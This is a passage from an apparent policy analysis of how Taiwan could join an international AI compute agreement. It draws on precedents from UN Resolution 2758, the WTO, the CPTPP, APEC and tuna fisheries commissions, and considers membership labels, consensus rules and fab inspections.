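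Chen replies that the Secretariat cannot decide such questions for the members. In 1947 an Assistant Secretary-General conceded that a Secretariat legal opinion "could not, and was not intended to" affect what other UN organs did. This argument is legally persuasive, but UN staff still rely on the memorandums when they issue badges, label documents and receive treaty papers.

The resolution did not automatically bind UN agencies, so each made its own decision. The Secretary-General sent them the resolution the day after the vote, along with a 1950 recommendation that they take the Assembly's attitude on such matters into account. UNESCO's board recognised the PRC within four days, by 25 votes to 2, and the International Labour Organisation's governing body followed in November, by 36 to 3. A compute agreement hosted by a UN agency would therefore operate under that agency's own decision on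 who represents China, as well as the Secretariat's practices.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Both sides have recently argued their case more actively. Beijing issued its letter and position paper within two days of each other in September 2025, after several governments spoke in support of Taiwan at the General Assembly. In September 2026 President Lai repeated that the resolution concerns only the PRC's representation. The Chinese foreign ministry called this a distortion that exposed his separatism, according to Global Times' *Lai authorities’ distortion of UNGA Resolution 2758 exposes separatist nature* (2026).

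Beijing also writes its reading into agreements with other governments. On 21 October 2026 the Chinese and Russian prime ministers issued a communiqué declaring the resolution's authority beyond challenge, and Russia reaffirmed that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. It was the second such Chinese–Russian document of the year, according to a study by a Taiwanese security association reported in *安保協會揭中國「文件戰」* (彭, 2026). The association calls this method "document warfare", in which Beijing repeats the claim in one text after another until it looks like settled international opinion.

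Opposition to Beijing's reading has also spread. In 2023 the United States was the only government Chen could find that had publicly challenged it. *2758號決議隻字未提台灣! 外交部籲聯合國勿配合中國消滅中華民國* (張, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Taipei's foreign ministry was listing the United States, Japan, Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands, Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Belgium and the EU as opponents. The list is weaker evidence of diplomatic opposition than it looks, because it counts a country if either its government or its parliament has objected, and a parliamentary motion need not change what diplomats do.

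The US House of Representatives passed a Taiwan International Solidarity Act in 2023 and again in 2025. The bill would state in American law that Resolution 2758 did not address the representation of Taiwan or its people and took no position on sovereignty. House passage alone does not make it law. If enacted, it would bind American officials but not UN officials. It would, however, make it harder for an American negotiator to sign a compute agreement that adopted Beijing's wording.

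### A UN host or a free-standing body

The UN already has two bodies on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and other groups.

The panel's experts serve as individuals, so a Taiwanese scientist could in principle be one of them. But the Secretary-General proposes the candidates, no more than two may share a nationality, and the Secretariat, following its usual practice, would presumably count a Taiwanese scientist as Chinese. Taipei's officials cannot attend the dialogue as a government. Taiwanese companies might be able to attend as private participants, although Beijing asserted in a 2025 letter that Taiwan needs its consent even to join in the activities of bodies reserved for states.

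Taiwan's absence does some harm to a forum that publishes reports and holds discussions, but it would do much more to an agreement with inspections. A UN inspectorate that followed the second memorandum of 2010 could not treat any authority in Taiwan as a government able to file a production report, license an export or order customs to hold a shipment. It would have to go through Beijing or rely on TSMC's voluntary cooperation. UN practice is not always this rigid. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the PRC in 1971 but has kept inspecting Taiwan's nuclear facilities, under commitments that predate the change.

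A free-standing body would not be one of the "organizations related to" the UN, even if that phrase is read broadly. Its founders could write their own participation clause, hire their own staff and choose what to call Taiwan in documents. Their only remaining business with the UN Secretariat would be registering the treaty, which the Charter requires of UN members. Registration need not reopen the dispute over Taiwan's status, because the UN's standing notice on registered treaties disclaims any judgement on the status of a party.

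Beijing would probably ask for the founding text to refer to Resolution 2758, as it has with Russia, and Washington would want either its own reading of the resolution or no mention of it. Leaving it out would be the easiest compromise. Inspectors need to know who will let them into the fab and who is accountable for a false report, and the agreement can name those authorities without taking a position on what the General Assembly decided in 1971.

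## Joining as a customs territory: the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a free-standing body whose own participation clause covers Taiwan. Taiwan has been a full member since 1 January 2002, three weeks after the PRC joined. This is an encouraging precedent for a compute agreement because Taipei and Beijing belong to the same organisation and both have binding obligations as members.

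### A test of autonomy

The clause is older than the dispute over Taiwan. It comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's forerunner, which took effect in 1948, when European empires still ran colonies that had their own tariffs. The GATT defined a customs territory as a territory that keeps separate tariffs or other trade rules for a substantial part of its trade with other territories, and such a territory could join in two ways.

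One way to join was sponsorship, which the WTO's *Article XXVI*, a guide to that part of the GATT, describes. A government accepted the agreement for its colonies as well as itself. If a colony then gained "full autonomy in the conduct of its external commercial relations" and in the other matters the GATT covered, the responsible government could declare this, and the colony became a contracting party (the GATT's term for a member). Britain sponsored Hong Kong in 1986, and Portugal sponsored Macao in 1991.

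The other way was Article XXXIII, which SUNS (1990), a Geneva newsletter on trade and development, quoted when Taiwan applied. It let "a government acting on behalf of a separate customs territory" with the same autonomy join on terms agreed with the members, who decided by a two-thirds majority. Taiwan chose this route because it needed no sponsor. The only possible sponsor was Beijing, and Taipei would not ask its permission. But in September 1992 SUNS reported that under the existing rules Taiwan's entry as a customs territory depended on the PRC. That is a fair reading of the sponsorship clause, but Article XXXIII contains no such condition.

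When governments founded the WTO in 1995, they kept the test of autonomy in Article XII of its founding agreement but simplified the wording. "Any State or separate customs territory" that passes the test may join, so the territory itself becomes the member. Under an explanatory note, "country" in the WTO's agreements includes a customs territory that is a member, and "national" refers to that territory. The WTO (2021) reported that Curaçao, a Caribbean island within the Kingdom of the Netherlands, had applied under Article XII, as Taiwan did.

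### From application to membership

The ROC helped found the GATT but withdrew in 1950, after losing the mainland. Taipei applied to return on 1 January 1990 as the "Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu" (Qin 1992, *GATT Membership for Taiwan*). The name lists the islands Taipei governs, so Taipei could apply without claiming to be a state or to represent the rest of China.

The application did not reach the GATT's Council for more than two years. The PRC, which had asked in 1986 to resume China's old seat, insisted that members settle its own request first. It also wanted Taiwan treated as a customs territory "of China", whose entry would need Beijing's approval.

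The Council's chairman, the Indian ambassador B. K. Zutshi, announced a compromise on 29 September 1992. SUNS's *GATT Council Establishes Working Party on Accession of "Chinese Taipeh"* (1992) reported its terms:

- Everyone acknowledged that there was only one China, for which Zutshi cited Resolution 2758.
- A working party would examine Taiwan's application, but the Council would adopt the terms of China's entry before it turned to Taiwan's.
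- Taiwan's delegates would be represented on the same terms as those of Hong Kong and Macao, and this would have no bearing on sovereignty.

Beijing gained more than the right to join first. Talks on its own application had almost stopped after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, and SUNS reported that members agreed to restart them in return for considering Taiwan's. Taipei got its working party without having to sign the sentence about one China, which Zutshi instead read into the Council's minutes. If Beijing insists that a compute agreement include a sentence that Taipei cannot sign, a chairman could likewise read it out at the founding conference and leave it out of the treaty.

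In practice, Taiwan had to wait for China. The report of the working party on Taiwan's application, published by the WTO, lists seven meetings by the end of 1994 and only four in the next seven years. The last was on 18 September 2001, the day after the working party on China finished. Ministers meeting at Doha approved China's entry on 10 November and Taiwan's on 11 November. The WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) and *Accession of the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu* (2001) rely on the same paragraph of Article XII, although China joined as a state and Taiwan as a customs territory. The rules allowed a vote, but Dawn's *Taiwan's membership approved by WTO* (2001) reports that members simply raised no objection.

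The next day the customs territory accepted the terms, and Taiwan's legislature and president then approved them. The WTO's *Notification of Acceptance* (2001) attributes the acceptance to the territory's "Government". Nine years later, UN lawyers maintained that the authorities in Taipei are not a government. The WTO could use the word because it is not a UN agency and has its own rules on membership.

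Beijing had no vote on Taiwan's accession, since the PRC did not become a WTO member until 11 December 2001. It still secured entry before Taiwan because other governments wanted China in the organisation. Under the compute agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the PRC would be a founding member with a veto, which is a much stronger position. Founding membership would also automatically satisfy its demand to enter first, which took up most of the 1990s at the WTO and its predecessor.

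### What membership gives Taiwan

Each member has one vote, but members nearly always decide by consensus, meaning that no member present at the meeting formally objects. Taiwan, like any member, can therefore block a decision. In March 2026, 164 members had agreed to extend the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension, according to the USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026).

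Taiwan's WTO duties extend well into domestic policy. The WTO working party's report lists more than 60 paragraphs containing commitments that went into Taiwan's terms of entry. During the negotiations, members questioned some ordinary domestic regulations, such as a rule that a company needed capital of at least NT$5 million before it could register as an importer or exporter.

Taiwan also answers to other governments for how it applies these rules. In periodic trade policy reviews, the WTO's staff write a report on a member, and other members send that member questions. Taiwan received more than 400 written questions from 22 members for its 2018 review (Laourou, 2018, *Concluding Remarks by the Chairperson of the Trade Policy Review Body*). For the next review, the staff asked Taipei directly to clarify its policies and wrote a 121-page report (WTO, 2023, *Trade Policy Review*). Production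 reports under a compute agreement would be more detailed and more sensitive, but they would need a channel that already works between officials in Taipei and an international secretariat.

Members can also take each other to the WTO's dispute panels. In 2008 Taiwan, the United States and Japan complained that the European Communities were charging duties on flat-panel displays and other electronic goods that they had promised to admit duty-free. A panel ruled for all three in 2010. Taiwan did not need any government's recognition to bring the case, and any other member could bring one against Taiwan without recognising it.

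### Quarrels over names

The dispute over what to call Taiwan continued after it joined. Taipei calls its office in Geneva a "permanent mission", as states do. Beijing has pressed for "economic and trade office", the title Hong Kong and Macao use, because the 1992 compromise gave Taiwan's delegates the same status as theirs.

A similar dispute delayed Taiwan's entry to the WTO's procurement agreement, whose parties open government contracts to each other's companies. Each party has to list the public bodies whose contracts it will open, and Beijing objected that the titles of Taiwan's public bodies sounded like those of a sovereign state. The parties invited Taiwan to join in December 2008, on the understanding that the titles had no implications for sovereignty. A compute agreement could face the same delay, because it would have to name the ministries that license exports and let inspectors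 in.

The most damaging quarrel came in 2026, when Cameroon hosted the ministerial conference. On 21 February it issued travel papers that gave the Taiwanese delegates' nationality as "Taiwan, Province of China". Taiwan's delegation suggested alternatives used at earlier conferences, got no answer, and withdrew on 20 March. In its *Statement on our Involuntary Absence of the MC14* (2026), the delegation argued that a host's foreign policy had overridden a member's rights. That evening Cameroon sent a visa exemption. The delegation stayed away because, it said, the document misspelled several names and listed the men as women. The Taipei Times reported that it was the first ministerial conference Taiwan had declined to attend since 2001.

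Only a member who is present can object, so Taiwan lost its power to block decisions at that conference, although its legal status had not changed. The founders of a compute agreement could guard against this by agreeing on the wording of travel papers in advance and by letting any party take part and object remotely. Inspectors would need the same protection, since a government could cripple an inspection by delaying their visas.

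### The Pacific trade pact

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact of 12 members including Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, has the same clause, which allows "any State or separate customs territory" to apply. Taiwan applied in September 2021, six days after the PRC, and has been waiting for more than five years.

As of November 2026, CPTPP members had not set up a working group on Taiwan, the first formal step toward accession, according to Newtalk's *台灣申入CPTPP* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain leads Philippine CPTPP accession talks* (2026) reported that at a meeting in Hanoi on 27 November, the members agreed to open talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates. All three had applied after Taiwan.

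Every current member of the CPTPP must agree before talks on Taiwan's entry can begin, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site citing the Kyodo news agency. A single government that fears Beijing's reaction can therefore stop Taiwan, although Beijing has no vote. Taiwan's trade policy is probably not the obstacle, since a Japanese scholar quoted in SETN's *日媒揭「中國因素」阻礙台灣加入CPTPP* thinks that it fully meets the pact's conditions.

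Michael Reilly, a former British representative in Taipei, gave Newtalk a more mundane explanation: members have more urgent business, and their trade with Taiwan is too small to justify risking economic retaliation from Beijing. Some may also doubt that Taiwan would stay committed after a change of government. Costa Rica finished its own negotiations in 2026 and then withdrew in October, partly because its farmers objected.

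The 1992 compromise is hard to repeat in the CPTPP. GATT members wanted China to join and could offer to admit it before Taiwan, whereas CPTPP members have not opened talks with China or Taiwan. They agreed in Hanoi to set up "a cooperation platform on economic coercion", according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026), which may in time make them less afraid of retaliation.

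If Reilly is right, Taiwan has a better chance of taking part in a compute agreement than its record with the CPTPP suggests. Members of a trade pact lose little by delaying Taiwan's admission, because the pact works almost as well without it. But a compute agreement that left Taiwan out would miss most of the world's production of advanced AI chips, and even Beijing would have reason to want those chips counted.

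### Whether AI chips fit a trade clause

The duties that a compute agreement might impose on Taiwan are not all equally close to trade.

| Duty | Closest WTO practice | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing exports | Limits on export restrictions, with an exception for security | Good |
| Reporting production | Subsidy notifications and trade policy reviews | Fairly good |
| Admitting inspectors to fabs | Factory visits in anti-dumping cases | Partial |
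| Capping output | None for industrial goods | Poor |
| Limiting computing inside Taiwan | None | Poor |

China would find it awkward to deny that chip exports are a matter of trade, because in December 2022 it filed a WTO complaint against American export controls on advanced chips. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to review national security decisions. WTO rules generally forbid members to ban exports, so Taiwan too would have to rely on the security exception if it refused chips to WTO members outside the compute agreement. Nobody has tested whether the exception covers such a refusal.

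Anti-dumping visits are a precedent for inspections. When a government suspects a foreign company of dumping, which usually means selling abroad for less than at home, its officials may visit the company's factories to check the figures. They can do so only if the company agrees and the company's government does not object. Inspections for hidden production could not work under those conditions, because a company hiding production would refuse.

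Limits on computing are the hardest to present as trade measures, because a rule about which AI models a data centre in Taiwan may train would apply even if no chip, service or data crossed a border.

The WTO requires a customs territory to have autonomy over its external trade and also over "the other matters provided for" in the WTO agreement. If a compute agreement used the same words, those matters would include inspections and limits on computing. Taipei controls both in practice, so Taiwan would pass the test. Beijing could accept "customs territory" as a label for trade, but it might not accept the label for powers that look more like policing and defence.

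### Drafting a clause for chips

A drafter could replace the trade test with one about chips and open the agreement to "any State, and any territory with autonomous control of chip production and export". Inspectors need an authority that can let them into the fab and stop a shipment, and this wording describes one. But every other leading producer is a state, so Taiwan would be the only obvious territory to qualify. The GATT's category was easier for Beijing to accept because it came from colonial history and already included Hong Kong and Macao.

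A safer clause would admit "any State and any other member of the World Trade Organization". This wording covers Taiwan without describing it and would not require Beijing to accept a new category. A separate article could require every party to give inspectors access to the plants under its control. Hong Kong and Macao could also join. Their membership would matter if the parties decided by majority vote, since Beijing could probably count on their support, but it would matter much less under the consensus rule that Scher and colleagues propose.

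Beijing could still reply that it accepted Taiwan's WTO membership only for trade. It might then offer to sponsor Taiwan, as Britain sponsored Hong Kong. Taipei would refuse, so the clause should let each qualifying member sign for itself.

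## Joining as an economy: APEC

If Beijing accepts the label "customs territory" only for trade, negotiators could consider "economy", a term with even less legal content. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) uses it for all 21 of its members. Taiwan has been a full member since 1991 under the name "Chinese Taipei", and the PRC and Hong Kong are members too. In November 2026 the PRC hosted APEC's annual summit in Shenzhen, which tested how well this arrangement protects Taiwan when Beijing controls the invitations and the border.

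### Members without a treaty

Governments around the Pacific set up APEC in 1989 to discuss trade and growth. It has no founding treaty, so there is no participation clause to interpret and no depositary who might refuse Taiwan's documents. New members join when the existing ones agree. In their Shenzhen declaration, *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), APEC's leaders reaffirmed that their cooperation is voluntary and non-binding and that they decide by consensus.

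APEC avoids language suggesting that its members are states. Its summit is called the "Economic Leaders' Meeting", which allows the chief executive of Hong Kong to attend alongside presidents and prime ministers.

Unlike the WTO, which has a test for a "separate customs territory", APEC has no test for an "economy", and no legal rights or duties follow from the term. Nobody therefore has to decide who governs Taiwan, and Beijing gives up very little by accepting the word. A compute agreement would have to give the term legal content, because it would have to name the authority in each economy that answers to inspectors. Beijing would then object to that clause instead.

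### The memorandum of 1991

Beijing insisted on joining the WTO before Taiwan, but it entered APEC at the same time as Taiwan and Hong Kong, in November 1991. South Korea, which chaired APEC that year, negotiated the terms and recorded them in a memorandum of understanding. By the usual account, the memorandum sets Taiwan's name in APEC as "Chinese Taipei", which its athletes already used at the Olympics. It also bars Taiwan's foreign minister and deputy foreign minister from APEC meetings, so a minister responsible for economic affairs leads the delegation. This lowers the rank of Taiwan's representation somewhat, because APEC's main ministerial meeting is for foreign and trade ministers, and Taiwan can send only a trade minister.

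China's foreign ministry has long maintained that the memorandum rests on the one-China principle and distinguishes sovereign states from "regional economies", with the PRC as the only state among the three entrants. Taipei regards itself as a full member with equal rights. In *一封電郵寄達的APEC邀請函*, the Taiwanese policy researcher 魯 (2026) argues that APEC does not deal with recognition, so Taipei can demand equal treatment as a member without asking Beijing to recognise its government.

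The name "Chinese Taipei" works partly because it is ambiguous in English. In Chinese, Taipei writes 中華台北 (*Zhonghua Taibei*), where *Zhonghua* means "Chinese" in a broad cultural sense. Beijing often prefers 中国台北 (*Zhongguo Taibei*), which uses the ordinary name of the country and sounds more like "Taipei, China". Some Taiwanese media reported in 2026 that the invitation to Shenzhen had downgraded the name. According to 魯, the foreign minister corrected them, saying that Beijing had used Taipei's version. The founders of a compute agreement could preserve the ambiguity by making only the English text authoritative. If they also wanted an official Chinese text, they would have to agree on the characters in advance.

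### Who goes to the summit

Since the first leaders' meeting, in Seattle in 1993, Taiwan's president has sent an envoy instead of attending. *深圳APEC* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, lists the envoys. The first was Vincent Siew, then head of Taiwan's economic planning council. Later presidents sent a central bank governor, a Nobel laureate and, from 2005, business executives. Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC, was the envoy in 2006 and at nearly every summit from 2018 to 2023.

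Taiwan sends an envoy to the APEC summit in place of its president. A photo caption in The Star's *Asia-Pacific leaders call for shared trade benefits as Apec summit wraps up* (2025) lists Taiwan's "Senior Advisor" Lin Hsin-i alongside presidents and prime ministers. But Beijing has some influence over the choice of envoy, especially when China hosts.

China has hosted the summit three times. Twice, Taiwan's president at the time came from the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which rejects Beijing's claim to the island. In 2014 the president came from the Nationalist Party (KMT), which favours closer ties with Beijing.

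| | Shanghai, 2001 | Beijing, 2014 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's president | Chen Shui-bian (DPP) | Ma Ying-jeou (KMT) | Lai Ching-te (DPP) |
| Invitation | By fax | By hand, from a senior Chinese official | By email |
| Taipei's envoy | Li Yuan-zu, a former vice-president | Vincent Siew, by then a former vice-president | Stan Shih, founder of the computer maker Acer |
| Outcome | Beijing refused Li, and Taiwan stayed away | Siew attended | Shih attended |

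The 2001 summit is the only one Taiwan has missed. Li and Siew had held the same office, so rank alone cannot explain why Beijing refused Li and accepted Siew. The reason was probably political. In 2014 Beijing and Taipei had regular official contacts, and Beijing agreed to Taipei's request that an official of at least deputy-minister rank deliver the invitation. In 2026 Beijing was refusing to talk to President Lai, whom it calls a separatist.

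### Shenzhen: the public dispute

The first ministerial visits of the year went smoothly. In September, Labour Minister Hung Sun-han attended an APEC meeting in Nanjing. He was the first minister in Lai's government to visit China, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan minister says he was not 'belittled' on rare trip to China* (2026). Hung said he had the same rights there as other members (Focus Taiwan, *Labor minister says no 'downgrading' at China APEC meeting*, 2026). In October, Finance Minister Chuang Tsui-yun led Taiwan's delegation to an APEC meeting in Hong Kong (Focus Taiwan, *Finance minister leads Taiwan delegation to APEC meeting in Hong Kong*, 2026).

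The summit caused more trouble. On 2 November, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung confirmed that Beijing had emailed the invitation and that Taipei had protested (謝, 2026, *中國以電郵邀台出席APEC峰會 外交部表達嚴正抗議*). Lin added that unequal treatment would not make Taiwan give up its right to attend.

Taipei's complaint about the email was not very strong. As 魯 points out, APEC's hosting guidelines do not require anyone to deliver an invitation in person. They ask the host to invite all members at least eight weeks ahead, which for this summit meant by 23 September. A late invitation would therefore have been a better ground for protest than an emailed one. It was also unclear whether Beijing had singled Taiwan out. Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, told the legislature he did not know how the other members had received their invitations.

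On 4 November, Zhu Fenglian, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, answered that to attend, Taiwan had to follow the one-China principle, the relevant provisions of the memorandum, and established practices (Global Times, *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry set much the same conditions a week later.

Taipei wanted a written guarantee of equal treatment. On 12 November, Lai introduced Shih as his envoy and said Taiwan was taking part on an "equal basis", like all members, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026). Lai's spokesperson, Karen Kuo, objected to any member imposing "unilateral political conditions" on another. Beijing does not seem to have given the guarantee before the summit. Reuters' *Taiwan's APEC envoy says he will speak with other members*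 (2026), published on the day Shih left for Shenzhen, mentions the demand but no reply.

Shih went anyway. At the airport he called Taiwan an indispensable partner in the AI industry and promised to go "with a smile". He returned on 19 November. Each government had stated its own basis for the visit, and neither had to accept the other's, which is the main advantage of the APEC formula. But Taipei's delegates also had no agreed terms to rely on if Beijing treated them badly, which is why Taipei wanted something in writing.

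### Shenzhen: what unnamed officials added

Anonymous sources made more serious complaints after Shih returned home. webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026) relays a Taiwanese official's account to the island's Central News Agency. The official said Taipei and Beijing had held 17 rounds of negotiations between November 2024 and the end of the summit, but Beijing had still kept Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin out of a September meeting in Guangzhou on small and medium-sized businesses, citing political reasons.

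三立新聞網's *爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例* (2026) quotes an unnamed senior member of the delegation, who also counted 17 rounds of talks and mentioned a blocked minister. This may be the same person quoted in the other report, so the two reports may not be independent confirmation. The delegation member said the talks aimed to secure equal and dignified participation and the personal safety of Taiwan's delegates while in China.

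This account is only Taipei's version of events, but if it is accurate, Kung's exclusion matters much more than the email. The memorandum, as usually described, restricts foreign ministers, and Kung is an economics minister who wanted to attend an economic meeting. Beijing also admitted the labour minister that same month, so it seems to have decided case by case which ministers to let in.

Taipei insists that Beijing's conduct was a special case and sets no precedent. It has good reason to say so publicly, because Beijing's conditions for Taiwan's attendance include "established practices". If Taipei accepted an arrangement without protest in 2026, Beijing could later present it as an established practice.

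Most of Taiwan's participation went ahead. The Central News Agency reported that more than 400 Taiwanese representatives from over 25 ministries and agencies travelled to China for APEC meetings during the year. The known disputes concerned ministers and the summit, where status is most visible. A compute forum would depend mainly on engineers and customs officials, whom Beijing may find easier to admit.

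The delegation member also disclosed that the talks began with whether Taipei would agree to China hosting at all. Because APEC works by consensus, Taipei could in principle have delayed that decision until it had a written guarantee. Once members accepted China as host, Taipei could do little more than protest or stay away, and staying away would have hurt Taiwan more than China.

### What the leaders adopted on AI

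The Shenzhen declaration treats AI mainly as a source of economic growth. The leaders encouraged members to deal with risks such as data leaks, online fraud and the malicious use of AI. They supported the "responsible" use of new technologies, more investment in the infrastructure behind them, and reliable energy to run it. The declaration doesn't mention chips or computing power, and it sets no limits on AI development.

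The leaders also adopted a separate statement on technology and jobs, which Xinhua published as *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). Both documents build on earlier work. At their 2025 summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, the leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030, which opens with AI's potential to make economies more productive (APEC, 2025). A forum in July 2026 then issued a statement that, according to APEC (2026), encourages cooperation on secure development, responsible adoption, conditions for innovation, and wide participation.

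Taiwan is a member of APEC, which adopted these texts, but not of the G20 or the UN, which also adopt texts on AI. The APEC texts are not binding on any member. The discussions closest to a compute agreement have taken place on the sidelines of APEC meetings. Taiwan News reported that Lin Hsin-i and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed supply chains and semiconductors at Gyeongju.

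### A forum for talks on compute

APEC has the right members for first talks on counting AI chips. The United States, the PRC and Taiwan all belong, as do South Korea, which makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan, which supplies much of the chip industry's equipment and materials. The most important non-member is the Netherlands, the home of ASML. A new forum could call its members "economies", as APEC does, and include the Netherlands.

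Members of such a forum could agree on what counts as an AI chip and how to convert wafer counts into counts of finished chips. They could also voluntarily publish production figures, which would be close to the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose. Taiwanese officials could present their own figures without Beijing having to accept more than it already does in APEC.

The consensus rule could slow even modest projects. In May 2026 Taiwan set up an APEC fund for health care in ageing societies. A Taiwanese diplomat quoted in Focus Taiwan's *China delayed Taiwan's 1st major APEC fund in 10 years* (2026) said China had obstructed the fund for months. Beijing would have far stronger reasons to delay a Taiwanese project on chips.

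China may not host APEC again soon. The Shenzhen declaration lists hosts for every year from 2027 to 2034 except 2029, and China is not among them. But other hosts can give way to Beijing, as Cameroon did at the WTO. A compute forum should therefore settle the rules on invitations, ministers and safe passage before it chooses a host, while Taipei can still withhold its consent.

Verification would need a separate, binding agreement, because APEC has no inspectors and no penalty for members that publish false figures. Without such an agreement, inspectors in Taiwan would depend on Taipei's goodwill, and Taipei would have no right to inspect China in return. Any Taiwanese nationals on an inspection team would need Beijing's permission to enter China and protection from arrest there. After 17 rounds of talks, Taipei was still complaining about access even for a minister who wanted to attend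 a meeting on small businesses.

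## Joining as an entity: fisheries commissions and the diamond trade

APEC's term "economy" carries no obligations, so inspectors could not rely on it. Tuna fishing has produced a stronger formula. Taiwan belongs to several international fisheries commissions as a "fishing entity", and as one it has accepted binding catch limits and ship inspections. Taiwan was not a member of the Atlantic tuna commission, but the commission still cut Taiwan's quota for one species by about 70% for a year and got it to scrap 160 ships.

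### Why the tuna commissions needed Taiwan

Tuna cross oceans, and fleets catch many of them on the high seas, outside any country's waters. A ship there answers mainly to the government whose flag it flies. The countries that fish a stock therefore form a commission, agree on a total catch and divide it among themselves. A large fleet outside the commission can undermine the agreement by catching the fish the others agreed to leave.

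Taiwan has one of the largest distant-water fleets in the world. The commission for southern bluefin tuna reported that six fleets caught 12,972 tonnes, apparently in 2004, of which Taiwan took 1,298 (CCSBT, 2005). Quotas that covered only the other five fleets would have left out a tenth of that catch.

The case for including Taiwan in a compute agreement is even stronger, because it makes far more than a tenth of advanced AI chips. Fabs are also easier to track than ships because they can't be moved secretly, while a shipowner can escape a quota by registering a vessel under another country's flag.

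The comparison fails on territory. Fisheries treaties can describe Taiwan by its ships without mentioning the island, and inspectors can board those ships in mid-ocean. A chip agreement would have to deal with plants on the island, and anyone inspecting them would be on land that Beijing claims.

### How a fishing entity joins

The term "fishing entity" comes from the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995. Article 1, in the Centre for International Law's *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement* (1995), extends the agreement "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes) to "other fishing entities whose vessels fish on the high seas". An article in the Taiwanese law journal 政大法學評論 (2007) describes the concept as tailor-made for Taiwan. But the clause gave Taiwan no way to join the agreement, and the UN Secretary-General, who is the depositary, does not accept Taiwan's documents.

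WCPFC's *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*, adopted in 2000 for the western and central Pacific, lets a fishing entity be bound without signing. The convention lists the states that may sign, including China. Under Article 9 and Annex I, a fishing entity instead delivers a written instrument to the depositary, New Zealand, agreeing "to be bound by the regime established by this Convention". Thirty days later it takes on the convention's obligations and may join in the commission's decisions. It can withdraw on a year's notice. If it cannot settle a dispute with another member, either side can take it to binding arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The annex ends with a disclaimer that these provisions are "solely for the purposes of this Convention".

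Taiwan is named in a one-page document separate from the convention, WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000), and not in the convention itself. In this document, the negotiating conference invites "Chinese Taipei, as a fishing entity" to take part, and Chinese Taipei declares that it intends to. The chairman signed for the conference, so no government had to sign an agreement with Taipei. New Zealand keeps the original in its treaty archives.

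The PRC and Taiwan have sat together in this commission since its early years, as one of the WCPFC's meeting records shows. Other fisheries bodies have copied the approach. China and the "Chinese Taipei Fishing Entity" both signed the final act of the talks that produced a South Pacific fisheries convention, according to SPRFMO (2023), the organisation the convention created. Taipei handled its commitment to a North Pacific commission much as it would a treaty. Its representative in South Korea signed as a fishing entity at the foreign ministry in Seoul, and Taiwan's legislature then had to approve the documents, the Taipei Times reported in 2013.

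### What the entity can and cannot do

Taiwan's rights in fisheries commissions differ from one ocean to another. In the eastern Pacific, IATTC's *Convention for the Strengthening of the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission* (2003), known as the Antigua Convention, allows Taiwan, as a fishing entity, to be a full member of the commission but not a party to the convention. In the Atlantic, Taiwan is still a "cooperating" non-member without a vote. A 2019 protocol, reproduced in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol to amend the International Convention for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas* (2023), would give it most of a member's rights.

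| Can Taiwan ... | Western and central Pacific | Eastern Pacific | Atlantic, under the 2019 protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| block ordinary decisions? | No, a large majority can outvote it | Yes | No, but it may object and opt out |
| block the division of the catch? | Yes | Yes | No, but it may object and opt out |
| hold the chair? | No | Only if the members make an exception | No |
| help to choose the head of the secretariat? | No | Yes | Unclear |
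| take a dispute to binding arbitration? | Yes | No | Only if the other side agrees |

Taiwan's duties are closer to those of a state. In the western and central Pacific, a ship's master must stop and let officers of any commission member board and inspect. A fishing entity such as Taiwan counts as a member, so the wording seems to let Chinese officers board Taiwanese ships and vice versa, though practice depends on the commission's detailed boarding rules. Under the Antigua Convention, Taiwan must report on its fleet every six months, investigate suspected violations and impose penalties severe enough to deter them.

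The Antigua Convention also protects members who miss a meeting. A decision on the budget or on dividing the catch fails if an absent member writes within 30 days that it cannot agree. The same applies to ordinary decisions if "extraordinary and unforeseen circumstances" kept the member away. Taiwan had no such protection when it stayed away from the WTO conference in Cameroon. A compute agreement could adopt the rule and state that a refused visa counts as an extraordinary circumstance.

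The convention of the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) admits only states. Instead of amending it, the members created an "extended commission" made up of the same countries plus Taiwan. The extended commission sets the total catch and divides it, and its decisions stand unless the original commission overrules them. Taiwan joined in 2002 with a limit of 1,140 tonnes a year, according to CCSBT. The founders of a compute agreement could do the same if they had already adopted a text that admits only states. But the PRC does not belong to CCSBT. It would belong to the states-only body of a compute agreement, where it might be able to overrule decisions that Taiwan had helped to make.

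The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission has no comparable arrangement. Governments created it under the constitution of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and its membership rules do not allow a fishing entity to join. Taiwan has a large fleet in that ocean but attends only through invited experts, who have no vote.

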